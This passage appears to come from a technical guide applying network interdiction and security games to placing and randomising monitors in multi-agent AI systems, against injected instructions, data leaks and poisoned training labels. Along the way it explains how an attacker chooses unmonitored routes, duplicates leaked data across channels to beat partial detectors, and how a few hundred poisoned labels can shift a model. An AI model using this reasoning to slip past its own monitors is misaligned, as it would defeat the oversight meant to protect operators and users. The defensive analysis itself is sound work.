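The merger is this simple because x changes only the lengths, which appear in the attacker's objective. If a defensive action removed a channel instead, x would appear in the attacker's constraints, and the dual would contain products of two unknowns. Brown and colleagues avoid such products by leaving the channel open and adding a penalty large enough that the attacker has no reason to use it. They advise keeping the penalty small, because a large one weakens the bounds the software uses.

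Those bounds matter because the company can't install part of a monitor. Integer-programming software typically starts by allowing fractions, then eliminates them step by step. Allowing fractions makes the problem easier but the answer optimistic. With a budget of one, the fractional answer for the example is 0.28 of a monitor on P→K and 0.72 on C→K, which puts the attacker's chance at 0.52. The true figure is 1, because one whole monitor leaves a route open wherever it is placed. The fractions also aren't probabilities for a random placement, because lengths don't add up in this way when the placement is random.

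### What each budget buys

With six possible monitors there are 64 placements, few enough to check every one. The table compares the best placement for each budget with the result of adding monitors one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the attacker's chance. If several tie, the method takes the first in the order W→P, M→P, W→C, P→C, P→K, C→K.

| Monitors | Best placement | Attacker's best chance | Chance if added one at a time |
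|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Any | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | P→K, C→K | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | P→K, C→K and any other | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | P→K, C→K, W→C, P→C | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | The same four and any other | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | All | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first monitor brings no immediate gain on any channel, so the one-at-a-time method has no basis for choosing where to put it. It picks W→P because that channel comes first in the list, and then needs all six monitors to match the best placement of four. A version that stopped when no additional monitor brought an immediate gain would never install one.

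Breaking ties in favour of the better detector would fix the first two choices, because the method would pick P→K and then C→K. It would still stall at the third monitor. With P→K and C→K covered, three routes tie at 0.4: W→C→K, W→P→C→K and M→P→C→K. A monitor on W→C lowers the attacker's chance only on the first route, and one on P→C lowers it only on the other two. The company needs both monitors to reduce the attacker's best chance to 0.2.

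Adding one monitor may therefore bring no improvement and still be a step toward a good placement. It is better to compute the best result for several budgets before deciding how much to spend. Here, two or four monitors are sensible purchases, but buying three wastes one. Adding monitors one at a time can work well for other objectives, such as catching as many attacks as possible from a known set, but it isn't guaranteed to work well against an attacker who always moves to the weakest route.

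In this example, the best placement of four monitors includes the best placement of two. Brown and colleagues warn against relying on this pattern. A town with one bomb-disposal truck would station it in the centre, but a town with two might choose two other sites and leave the centre empty. For this reason, they consider the military practice of ranking assets and defending the list from the top seriously flawed. Ngo quotes John Lambert of Microsoft, "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs," and makes the related complaint that computer security teams often fix vulnerabilities in order of individual severity.

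### Radiation detectors and uncertain threats

The closest precedent for monitor placement is the search for smuggled nuclear material. *Two-Person Games for Stochastic Network Interdiction* (Nehme, 2009) places radiation detectors at border crossings when the smuggler can see them and picks the route with the best chance of getting through. The planner doesn't know where the smuggler will start, what the material is or how well it will be shielded, so the model includes many possible threats, each with a probability. For a given placement, it finds the best route for each threat and averages the smuggler's chances of success across the threats.

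Partial coverage can lower this average without lowering the worst case. Suppose 60% of the attackers who target the software company can only send mail and 40% can only publish web pages. A single monitor on M→P halves the mail attackers' chance of success, so the average falls from 1 to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The same monitor does nothing against an attacker who can use either entry. The operator should use the average only if attackers can't switch entries and the shares are based on better evidence than last year's incidents.

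Nehme's problem is easiest when each route crosses exactly one checkpoint, as it does when only one country installs detectors. If the planner also knows the threat, it can simply rank the crossings by the smuggler's chance of success and install detectors from the top of the list until the budget runs out. The same method would work for an agent system with a known attacker and monitors only on the final channels into its tools, provided that each attack passes through just one of those channels.

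With several possible threats, the problem is NP-complete even for one country, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. However, Nehme found that the best placement is easy to compute at certain budgets, and that each of these placements includes all the detectors from the ones for smaller budgets. Nehme tested the one-country methods on 136 road crossings from Canada and Mexico into the United States.

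In the one-country model, smugglers who rank the crossings in the same order, from easiest to hardest, can be merged into one averaged smuggler without changing the best placement of monitors. For example, two smugglers who differ only in their shielding may have different chances of getting through at every crossing but still rank the crossings the same way. An operator could likewise merge a crude and a polished version of the same malicious email, if the order of channels is the same for both versions and each attack passes only one monitor.

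*Network deployment of radiation detectors with physics‐based detection probability calculations* estimates detection probabilities with software that simulates how radiation travels through cargo and shielding. Operators of AI agents lack this advantage and have to rely on tests to estimate how well their language-model monitors detect attacks. An attacker may also see a monitor but misjudge its quality. *Securing a border under asymmetric information* (2014) studies this kind of problem at borders, with a planner and a smuggler who perceive the same system differently.

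### Larger graphs

Many agent systems are small enough for the simplest method, which is to try every possible placement of the monitors. The projects that Wang and colleagues sampled had a median of 28 connections. Five monitors can be placed on 28 channels in 98,280 ways, and a computer can evaluate each with one shortest-path calculation. But if 20 agents can all send messages to one another, they have 380 one-way channels, and there are about 10³³ ways to place monitors on 20 of them, which is too many to try.

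Lin and colleagues prove that finding the best visible placement is NP-hard even with one entry point, perfect sensors and equal costs, so probably no fast algorithm solves every case. Minimum cuts can be computed quickly, but this problem is harder because the attacker can strike every target that remains reachable, and a defender who can't protect all of them has to choose which to cut off. One monitor may help to protect several targets, but only in combination with others. Placement can also be hard with a single target. Nehme shows that if the smuggler's plans are known, the problem is easy with detectors at the borders of one or two countries but becomes NP-complete with a third. Agent systems with several layers of imperfect monitors have a similar structure.

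Decomposition methods can still often find the best placement without examining every route. Israeli and Wood alternate between two easier problems. They find the best placement against a short list of routes, then find the attacker's best reply to that placement in the full graph and add it to the list. The first step gives an upper bound on how well the defender can do, because the list is incomplete, and the second gives the result that the placement actually achieves. When the two are equal, the placement is optimal.

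For the software company with a budget of two monitors, the method could go as follows:

1. Start with only W→C→K on the list. The best placement is W→C and C→K, which appears to hold the attacker to 0.2.
2. The attacker replies with W→P→K, which has no monitor, and gets through with certainty. Add this route to the list.
3. The best placement against the two routes is P→K and C→K, which appears to hold the attacker to 0.4.
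4. The attacker's best reply in the full graph also succeeds with probability 0.4, so the placement is optimal.

The method needed only two of the five routes. Israeli and Wood use an enhanced form of Benders decomposition, a general technique that splits an optimisation problem in this way and adds constraints as it goes. They also add what they call supervalid inequalities. A placement can beat the best one found so far only if it lengthens the route that the attacker chose in reply, so the software can ignore any placement that adds no monitor to that route. These inequalities may rule out some optimal placements, but they can rule out all of them only if the software has already found one. In their tests, the decomposition methods were orders of magnitude faster than solving the full program directly.

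When even this is too slow, the operator can accept a good placement without proving it is the best. Lin and colleagues' method, RADAR, starts with sensors everywhere and removes or downgrades them until the plan meets the limits on cost, server load and false alarms. At each step it looks for a change that gives a large saving for a small loss of protection, and afterwards it tries upgrades and swaps. On cases small enough to solve exactly, its average gap from the best result was 3.64% on a normalised scale.

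Starting from full coverage and removing monitors one at a time avoids the problem of a first monitor that seems useless, but it can still lead to a poor placement. In the example, removing P→C from the full set of six does no harm, because W→P and M→P still protect the routes through it. Removing W→P next raises the attacker's chance to 0.4. This leaves monitors on M→P, W→C, P→K and C→K, and moving the one on M→P to P→C brings the chance back to 0.2. Allowing swaps as well as removals would let the search find this improvement.

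### Attacks that force the system to change

So far the graph has stayed the same during the attack. A pipeline operator, by contrast, reroutes oil when a pipe fails. Brown and colleagues represent this with defender-attacker-defender models, which have three stages. The defender first protects some components, the attacker then disables some of the others, and the defender finally runs what is left as well as possible. In symbols:

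*Minimise over w, then maximise over x, then minimise over y, the cost of operation.*

Here w is the protection plan, x is the attack, and y is how the defender operates the system afterwards.

An agent system could need such a model if an attacker can flood the planner with jobs until it stops working. The company might then let the mail reader send urgent requests straight to the coding agent, which creates the route M→C→K. Monitors on P→K and C→K would still cover every route. Monitors on W→P, M→P and W→C also form a cut in the original graph, but they would miss the new route. An operator who expects to reroute work should include the emergency channels when computing a placement.

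Three-stage models are much harder to solve. If the last stage is a linear program, duality can turn it into a maximisation and merge it with the attack. But the merged problem still contains the attacker's yes-or-no choices of what to disable, so applying duality again usually can't reduce the model to a single program. Brown and colleagues expect most such models to need decomposition. For an agent system with only a few emergency arrangements, it may be simpler to draw each arrangement as a separate graph and choose one placement that does well on all of them.

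### A single intrusion or a volume

The shortest-route model suits attacks that need to succeed only once, such as a malicious instruction reaching the deployment key. If the harm grows with the amount that gets through, as when an agent leaks a customer database, a flow model may fit better, with the database as the entry point and the outside world as the target.

Suppose a database can supply two agents, one with 90 records an hour and the other with 25. Both pass the records to a third agent, which can send out 50 an hour by email, 30 through web requests and 20 in error logs. The maximum flow is 100 records an hour. A perfect monitor on email would cut it to 50, and one on the database's 90-record channel would cut it to 25. Either monitor is useful, but an attacker who needs to leak only one record could still leak it with certainty.

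The better monitor is on the larger of the two channels out of the database, which is not part of the minimum cut. The three exits form the minimum cut, with a combined capacity of 100, while the two database channels have a combined capacity of 115. But most of that 115 is in one channel, so a monitor there removes more capacity than a monitor on any one exit. Royset and Wood show that maximum-flow interdiction always amounts to choosing a cut and then spending the budget to remove as much of its capacity as possible.

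*Deterministic network interdiction* turns this into one program, again by duality. The program puts every node on either the source's side or the sink's side. For each channel from the source's side to the sink's side, either the defender uses resources to block it or its capacity counts as flow that can still get through. The program minimises the total capacity left open.

This problem is also hard. *On the power of randomization in network interdiction* (2013) describes Wollmer's fast method for removing a fixed number of arcs from a planar graph, one that can be drawn with no lines crossing. On general graphs, the problem is strongly NP-complete, so it stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small. The graphs of agent systems are often not planar, since even five agents that all talk to one another form a nonplanar graph.

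To solve the general problem, Royset and Wood replace the budget limit with a penalty for each unit of interdiction effort. They then set each channel's capacity to the smaller of its original capacity and the penalty for blocking it, and an ordinary minimum-cut calculation finds the best plan for that penalty. Repeating this with different penalties gives the best plans for many budgets. For the budgets that no penalty produces, they search through cuts that are nearly minimal. In their tests, this was 10 to 100 times faster than using a standard integer-programming solver for this second step.

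Monitors that stop only part of the flow need a different model. *Optimal Interdiction of Illegal Network Flow*, by Guo, An and colleagues, models drug smugglers who divide their goods among several roads, where each operating checkpoint stops a fixed share of what passes. A road's capacity is the most that smugglers can send along it without arousing obvious suspicion. An operator modelling leaked data could likewise set a channel's capacity just below the traffic level that triggers an alert. Guo and colleagues randomise which checkpoints operate, because smugglers watch for fixed ones and avoid them.

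Flow models require that as much leaves each intermediate node as enters it, apart from what a checkpoint stops. This suits drugs, because a shipment that takes one road can't also take another, and it is gone once the police seize it. Data isn't conserved in this way. An agent can send the same file through several channels, and if a monitor blocks it, the agent still has the original.

Suppose an agent receives ten customer records an hour and has three exits, each with room for all ten. Each exit has an independent monitor that stops half of the records sent through it. In a conserved-flow model, five records escape on average, however the attacker divides them among the exits. If the attacker instead sends every record through all three exits, all three monitors stop a given record only one time in eight, so 8.75 records escape on average. Sending every record twice through one exit would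 also let out more than the flow model predicts, an average of 7.5 records, if the monitor judged each attempt independently.

Copying doesn't cause this problem if every monitor blocks its channel completely. Each record that escapes must travel along at least one open route, so the long-run rate at which different records escape can't exceed the maximum flow through the open channels. Maximum-flow interdiction is therefore a reasonable way to choose which channels to close against a bulk leak, but a poor way to place detectors that miss some of what passes. It also understates the danger when the secret is small, because even the narrowest channel can carry a password. A route model is better for small secrets, but an attacker who sends copies along several routes can succeed more often than one who uses only the best route.

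## Random checks on separate targets

An attacker who already controls an agent doesn't need a route through the rest of the system. Suppose someone has taken over one of the software company's agents, which can publish code, email customers and edit the internal wiki. Misusing the code permission would cause 10 units of harm, the email permission 6 and the wiki permission 2. The company has one monitor, which can check one permission in each run and always stops misuse of that permission. If it always checks code publishing, the attacker emails the customers instead and causes 6 units of harm. Choosing which permission to check at random can lower the expected harm, and security games are the standard way to work out how likely each check should be.

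### Payoffs and coverage

In the standard model, which Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, set out in a compact form, an attack is a strike on one target. Their example of one target's four payoffs is:

| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | 5 | −20 |
| **Attacker** | −10 | 30 |

A target is covered in a given run if a monitor is checking it, and its coverage probability, c, is the share of runs in which this happens. The expected payoff of an attack, for either side, is:

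*U = c × U(covered) + (1 − c) × U(uncovered)*

With coverage of 0.5, an attack on this target is worth 10 to the attacker and −7.5 to the defender. With coverage of 0.75, it is worth 0 to the attacker, who then has no reason to attack.

The model assumes that the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether that target is covered. That assumption seems reasonable for the company's three permissions, but it would fail for two permissions that are harmful only in combination, such as reading customer records and sending mail.

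In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of this game, the defender commits to the coverage probabilities that are best for her, and the attacker strikes the target with the highest expected payoff for him, breaking ties in her favour.

### Levelling the expected losses

If the game is zero-sum, the solution takes a few lines of arithmetic. The company adds coverage where the expected loss is highest, until the monitor's time runs out:

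1. With no coverage, the attacker would publish code and cost the company 10. All the coverage goes there at first.
2. When coverage of code publishing reaches 0.4, its expected loss is 10 × 0.6 = 6, the same as for email. Adding more coverage to publishing alone would now just send the attacker to email.
3. The company therefore raises both together and keeps their expected losses equal. To bring both down to some level v, it needs coverage of 1 − v/10 on publishing and 1 − v/6 on email.
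4. One monitor can supply a total coverage of 1. The two amounts add up to 1 when v = 3.75, which gives coverage of 0.625 on publishing and 0.375 on email.

The wiki gets no checks, because unchecked misuse of it causes a loss of only 2. Any time spent checking it would raise the expected loss from one of the other two permissions above 3.75.

The table compares these odds with some simpler rules.

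| Rule | Coverage: publishing, email, wiki | Expected loss from the attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always check the largest | 1, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Equal odds | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6.67 |
| Odds in proportion to loss | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 4.44 |
| Equal expected losses | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75 |

Checking every target with equal probability does worse here than a fixed placement, so randomising without weighting the targets can leave an operator less safe than not randomising at all.

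The same calculation shows how much each extra monitor helps. With two monitors, the expected loss falls to 1.30, and the wiki now gets some coverage (0.35, against 0.87 for publishing and 0.78 for email). The first monitor therefore reduces the expected loss by 6.25 units, the second by 2.45 and the third by 1.30.

Real monitors miss some attacks. If a monitor catches an attack it checks with probability d, the expected loss at a target is L × (1 − d × c). With d = 0.8, the best odds of checking become 0.69 for code publishing and 0.31 for email, and the expected loss rises to 4.5. A weaker monitor should spend more of its time on the target with the largest loss. At d = 0.4 or below, the company should check code publishing in every run, because the expected loss there is still at least 6 and the attacker has no reason to switch to email. Randomising therefore helps only if the monitor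 is good enough that an attacker would avoid a target it always checked.

### Attackers with other aims

When the game isn't zero-sum, the defender equalizes the attacker's expected payoffs instead of her own losses. Kiekintveld and colleagues' results imply that she can compute the optimal odds from the attacker's payoffs alone, as long as coverage always helps her and hurts the attacker. Her own payoffs matter only for predicting which of the tied targets the attacker will strike.

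Suppose the attacker wants only to boast of a break-in and values the three permissions equally. The company then covers each of them a third of the time. All three are equally attractive, so under the tie-breaking rule the attacker chooses the wiki, and the expected loss is 1.33. The company can make the attacker strictly prefer the wiki with the usual small shift, lowering the wiki's coverage to 0.32 and raising the other two to 0.34. The expected loss is then 1.36.

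For this reason, Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Multidefender Security Games*, consider the rule reasonable when there is a single defender. It fails with several defenders, because a choice that favours one may hurt another. This could happen in a company where separate teams guard separate permissions.

The prediction also relies on knowing what the attacker wants. If this attacker instead wants to do as much damage as possible, the same odds leave an expected loss of 6.6 from code publishing. The zero-sum odds keep the expected loss to 3.75 or less whatever the attacker wants, so they are safer for an operator with little evidence about motives.

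### Solving large games

Ten monitors can cover 100 targets in about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways. Earlier methods had to consider a probability for each placement. Kiekintveld and colleagues avoided this by using one coverage probability per target, which is enough because the payoffs depend only on whether the attacked target is covered.

Their program ERASER has a variable for each target, equal to 1 if that target is attacked and 0 otherwise. The constraints ensure that the attacked target is one of the attacker's best choices, and the program maximises the defender's payoff from that attack. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the program selects the one that is best for the defender, as the equilibrium requires.

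ORIGAMI is faster, but it requires that coverage help the defender and hurt the attacker at every target. It sorts the targets by how much the attacker would gain from each if it were uncovered, then adds them to the covered group one at a time while keeping the attacker indifferent among them, as in the three-permission example. It stops when the monitors run out or when some target reaches full coverage. In the second case, the attacker can still attack that target for the same payoff, so more coverage elsewhere achieves nothing. This happens to the company when its monitor's detection probability is below 0.4.

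The fastest earlier method took an average of 4.68 minutes to solve random games with 20 targets and five guards, while ERASER took 0.002 seconds. ERASER needed about 13 minutes for games with 3,000 targets and 25 guards, which ORIGAMI solved in seconds. In a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 guards, ORIGAMI took an hour and a half on a 2009 computer. Few agent systems have close to a million permissions, so computing time is unlikely to stop an operator from using this model.

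The coverage probabilities still have to become actual placements. Tossing a separate coin for each permission would not work. With the two-monitor odds of 0.87, 0.78 and 0.35, about 24% of runs would call for three monitors. The company should instead draw a pair of permissions in each run:

| Permissions checked | Probability |
|---|---|
| Publishing and email | 0.65 |
| Publishing and wiki | 0.22 |
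| Email and wiki | 0.13 |

For each permission, the probabilities of the rows that contain it add up to its coverage probability. Kiekintveld and colleagues show that a random draw matching the coverage probabilities always exists if the monitors are interchangeable, each can cover any one target, no coverage probability exceeds 1 and the coverage probabilities add up to no more than the number of monitors.

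### Monitors that cover several targets at once

An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, so each assignment covers at least two flights. Kiekintveld and colleagues call a group of targets covered by one assignment a schedule. Their program ERASER-C assigns a probability to each schedule and computes the coverage of each target by adding up the probabilities of the schedules that contain it. It can also handle guards of different types, such as marshals who start from different cities.

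Schedules can help a defender. If the company's monitor could check publishing and email together, but the wiki only on its own, it would do best to check the pair with probability 0.83 and the wiki with probability 0.17. The expected loss would then fall from 3.75 to 1.67.

They also rule out some combinations of coverage. Suppose a guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3. Covering targets 1 and 3 half the time each means covering target 2 all the time, even if nobody would attack it.

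Monitoring probabilities can also look feasible when no set of real placements would produce them. Suppose two monitors can each take one of four pairs of targets: 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3, or 4 and 5. Giving each pair a probability of one half uses two monitors on average and appears to cover the first three targets in every run and the last two in half of them. But covering targets 1, 2 and 3 in the same run takes both monitors, which leaves none for targets 4 and 5. Kiekintveld and colleagues warn that this can happen when pairs form a loop with an odd number of targets, as the first three pairs do here. Flight schedules in their model contain no such loops. On a large test based on a week of real flights, with invented payoffs and staffing, ERASER-C took 1.57 seconds, while the earlier method ran out of memory.

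### When the attacker may not be watching

An attacker who sends one malicious email and moves on may never learn the odds that each target is checked. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's Stackelberg odds are still a Nash equilibrium strategy if each monitor can cover any part of its schedule.

The defender's Nash strategies in a security game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. Suppose a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could then increase coverage on all the attacker's favourite targets, trimming coverage where necessary to keep them the favourites. An attack on any of them would now hurt the defender less, so the original strategy can't have been the best. Every Stackelberg strategy is therefore also a Nash strategy when this trimming is possible, which it is only if a monitor can skip part of its schedule.

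If the monitors are also interchangeable and each covers a single target, there is normally only one optimal set of odds. The three-permission example and Los Angeles airport meet these conditions. The air marshals do not, because each marshal has to cover both flights of a round trip.

Korzhyk and colleagues show what can go wrong with a game in which one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4:

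| Target | Defender: covered, uncovered | Attacker: covered, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | −2, −3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to strike target 1, which could be a decoy. If the attacker is watching, the defender should split the guard's time evenly between the two pairs of targets. Targets 1 and 2 are then both worth 3.5 to the attacker, who breaks the tie by striking the decoy, and the defender gets 9.5. The guard spends half the time on targets the attacker doesn't want, because this keeps the decoy attractive. If the attacker isn't watching, that time is wasted. The only Nash strategy is to guard targets 1 and 2 constantly, in which case the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender gets −2. A guard who could cover target 2 without target 1 would remove the conflict between the two strategies.

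In Korzhyk and colleagues' experiments, such conflicts were extremely rare even when guards had to complete their schedules. They were much more common when the attacker could strike several targets at once. In one example, the defender has one guard for three targets, and the attacker can strike two of them. The defender loses 11 units if the first target is attacked while uncovered and 10 if it is attacked while covered. For each of the other targets, the defender loses 3 units if it is uncovered and nothing if it is covered. If the attacker is watching, the guard should cover the first target two-thirds of the time to discourage an attack there. If the attacker is not watching, the guard should never cover the first target, because doing so would reduce the loss by only 1 unit, compared with 3 at either of the others.

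Similarly, a monitor that raises an alarm only after customer data has left the company recovers little of the loss, so most of its value comes from deterrence. Attackers must know about the monitor to be deterred by it.

### Airports, flights and harbours

Los Angeles International Airport began using its patrol scheduler, ARMOR, in August 2007. Before then, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), police kept a single checkpoint in one place all day and chose each day's location from a fixed, repeating sequence, so a patient observer could have predicted the next one. ARMOR moved the checkpoints during the day and gave more weight to important targets.

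The US Federal Air Marshals started limited use of IRIS in October 2009. They had to choose among some 27,000 domestic and 2,000 international flights a day. The US Coast Guard has used a similar program, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols.

It is much less clear whether these programs reduced harm. Taylor and colleagues, at least two of whom had helped to build ARMOR, assembled several kinds of evidence. In the game-theoretic model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams assigned with equal odds. This result assumes that attackers behave as the model predicts and value the targets as the experts estimated. When they varied some of these assumptions, quadrupling the police's loss from a successful attack barely changed the schedule, and less favourable tie-breaking had little effect on the police's payoffs. They acknowledge, though, that arbitrary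 changes in the payoffs can change the schedule arbitrarily.

The laboratory evidence is more persuasive, because people chose the attacks. Paid volunteers tried to steal pirates' gold in a game, with varying amounts of information about how the pirates guarded it. ARMOR's odds did better than equal odds in every condition. But volunteers may not plan as terrorists do.

At the airport, seven checkpoint stops in January 2009 turned up firearms. Taylor and colleagues call these finds encouraging but not conclusive. Even "encouraging" may be too strong, because nobody knows how many guns the old schedule would have found. The airport had also increased its security budget and begun staffing several checkpoints at once, which would probably have produced more finds under any schedule.

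The most important benefit is the number of attacks prevented, but Taylor and colleagues consider deterrence generally impossible to measure directly. Switching the system on and off on different days would be a fairer test, but they judge it impractical at best and unethical at worst. *Security Applications*, a 2009 paper on the lessons of these deployments, also notes that controlled field experiments are often impossible and that laboratory studies leave out some features of the problem.

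Economists have nevertheless put a value on the programs. Von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, report these median estimates, in 2017 dollars:

| Program | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS (air marshals) | $1.8 million | $530 million |
| PROTECT (Coast Guard) | $0.7 million | $36 million |
| ARMOR (Los Angeles airport) | $1.1 million | $29 million |

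These figures come from models of costs and risks. The team classed ARMOR's benefit as a cost saving and PROTECT's as a reduction in vulnerability. They found benefits the hardest part to estimate, and also had difficulty estimating how well security had worked before each program. In an earlier study of the airport patrols and air marshals, *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies*, Farrow and von Winterfeldt (2020) had sparse data. They relied on an assumption of rationality to value improvements without knowing the absolute level of security, and reported large uncertainty about how far risk had fallen. The evaluators were also not fully independent, since the research centre that produced the 2022 report had funded Kiekintveld and colleagues' algorithms.

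The deployments are therefore good evidence that large organisations can run randomised schedules in daily work, but weak evidence that the schedules prevent attacks. An operator of AI agents can test prevention more easily, because it can simulate attacks on a test copy of the system without hurting anyone, switch the monitors off in half the runs, and compare the results.

### A proposal for overseeing AI

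In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research concentrates too much on the models and neglects the incentives of the people who label data, test models and put them to use. They propose using security games to decide where limited oversight should go when companies train, evaluate and deploy language models. One of them, Milind Tambe, also worked on ARMOR and the algorithms for the air marshals. To support the proposal, they cite the "proven track record" of security game deployments and savings of over $100 million for the US government. That figure comes from benefit-cost analyses like those above, so it shouldn't count as a measured saving.

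Kim and colleagues propose random audits of the human feedback that developers use to train a model. An annotator might deliberately mislabel examples, and a few hundred bad ones can be enough to change the model's behaviour. The developer can recheck only some of the labels, so it commits to checking at random, with a focus on the most influential data and the most suspicious annotators. Kim and colleagues accept that annotators won't know the exact odds of being rechecked, but expect them to learn something about who gets rechecked. They treat full knowledge as a cautious assumption, reasoning that a policy that works against a well-informed attacker will probably work against a less informed one.

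That argument is sound when the attacker strikes one target and the auditor can check any of them. If each label is a target, however, an annotator who corrupts hundreds of labels strikes hundreds of targets, and Korzhyk and colleagues found that with multiple targets the best odds often depend on whether the attacker is watching. The labels' effects also combine, so one bad label may do nothing while 250 may do serious damage. It would probably be better to treat each annotator as a target. If one annotator submits 250 bad labels and the developer rechecks a random 1% of all labels, a perfect check has a 92% chance of catching at least one, and the developer can then discard everything from that annotator. This works less well if annotators collude. Kim and colleagues list collusion among the difficulties, along with noisy data, changing datasets and estimating how much harm a given label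 causes.

For evaluation, the targets are fields of use such as coding, medicine and law. Mistakes may be more frequent in coding but more harmful in medicine. The game assigns human experts and weaker language models to the fields, where they look for failures using any method they choose. The opponent may be a real attacker or uncertainty about where the model will fail. Treating uncertainty as an opponent is very cautious, because a model's mistakes in medicine don't become more common when reviewers move to law.

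Kim and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a good way to set payoffs that reflect rare disasters rather than average errors. Human and AI reviewers also make different kinds of mistakes, and existing models have no common way to represent them. Many tasks have several steps, so it is unclear what should count as one target. Records of past attacks are too limited to predict attackers' behavior reliably.

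Their third use is deciding which model should handle each task. A company might have a few expensive, reliable models and many cheap ones, and an attacker would look for sensitive tasks given to the cheap ones. Here "coverage" means assigning a better model, so the method could apply even where there is no monitor. The difficulties are at least as great. The company would have to assign tasks in real time while still learning how often each model fails at each one. The range of tasks is open-ended, unlike a list of airport terminals, and some failures appear only when models interact.

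Kim and colleagues don't report testing any of these ideas. Their proposal treats fields, tasks and pieces of data as separate targets, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has to pass through several agents to reach a target.

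## Random placement on routes through the network

One fixed monitor can't protect the software company's deployment key from an attacker who knows where the monitor is. Random checks solved a similar problem for separate permissions, where the attacker only had to pick a target. With the deployment key, the attacker must also travel through the network to reach the target, and a check on one channel can catch attacks on several routes.

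### One monitor

In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (1995), Alan Washburn and Kevin Wood solved the case of a single monitor whose location the attacker can't see. In their solution, each channel has a capacity of 1/d, where d is the detection probability of a monitor placed there, and F is the maximum flow from the entry points to the target. If both sides play optimally, the monitor catches the attack with probability 1/F.

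In the company's system, the capacity is 1/0.9 = 1.11 on P→K, 1/0.6 = 1.67 on C→K and 1/0.5 = 2 on each of the other four channels. The minimum cut is P→K and C→K, with a total capacity of 2.78, so the detection probability is 1/2.78 = 0.36.

To reach 0.36, the company watches each channel of the cut with a probability proportional to its capacity, so it watches P→K in 40% of runs and C→K in 60%. An attack through P→K then meets a working monitor with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and one through C→K with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Every route ends in one of these two channels, so the attacker has no better option. The company watches C→K more often because its monitor is weaker and the attacker would otherwise favour that channel.

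The attacker can also stop the company from doing better than 0.36 by choosing W→P→K with probability 0.4 and W→C→K with probability 0.6. A maximum flow could divide between the routes in these proportions. The table shows what the company would catch by watching any one channel.

| Channel watched | Share of attacks that cross it | Chance of catching the attack |
|---|---|---|
| P→K | 0.4 | 0.36 |
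| C→K | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| W→C | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| W→P | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| M→P or P→C | 0 | 0 |

No channel gives more than 0.36, so no random choice among them can either.

The same argument works on any graph. A maximum flow of F puts at most 1/d through each channel. An attacker who picks routes in proportion to that flow crosses any given channel with probability at most 1/(dF), so a monitor there catches at most d × 1/(dF) = 1/F of the attacks. The defender can watch each channel of the minimum cut with probability 1/(dF). These probabilities add up to 1, and every route crosses the cut at least once, so she catches an attack on any route with probability at least 1/F. The two bounds match because, by the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut.

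With perfect monitors, every capacity is 1 and F is the number of channels in the minimum cut. For larger budgets, Tsai, Yin and colleagues prove in *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security* that if the minimum cut has k channels and the defender has r perfect monitors, she should place them on r randomly chosen channels of the cut, which catches the attacker with probability r/k. This removes the sharp threshold of fixed placements. On a cut of ten channels, nine monitors placed at random for each run catch 90% of attacks.

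### Two monitors or more

With two monitors, the best fixed placement is P→K and C→K, which guarantees a detection probability of 0.60. The company can do slightly better by always watching C→K and placing the second monitor at random, on P→K with probability 0.7, W→C with probability 0.15 and P→C with probability 0.15.

| Route | Chance of catching the attack |
|---|---|
| W→P→K or M→P→K | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
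| W→C→K | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.63 |
| W→P→C→K or M→P→C→K | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.63 |

In the last two rows, the monitor on C→K catches 60% of attacks, and the second monitor may catch some of the other 40% when the draw puts it on the same route.

No other placement odds can guarantee a higher catch rate. Suppose the attacker takes M→P→K with probability 0.10, and W→C→K and W→P→C→K with probability 0.45 each. Then 0.9 of the attacks cross C→K, and a monitor there catches 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of all attacks. A second monitor adds at most 0.09 wherever it goes, and pairs that leave out C→K catch at most 0.45, so no pair catches more than 0.63.

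The advantage of randomising depends on the budget:

| Monitors | Detection guaranteed by the best fixed placement | By the best random placement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With three monitors, the company always watches C→K and two of the channels P→K, W→C and P→C, leaving out P→K in 20% of runs and each of the others in 40%. The third monitor doesn't improve detection in a fixed placement, but it raises detection by nine points in a random one. With four monitors, randomising no longer helps, because detection on W→C→K is at most 0.80 even when both of its channels are always monitored. In this example, randomising helps most when the company has more monitors than one good fixed placement needs but too few for the next.

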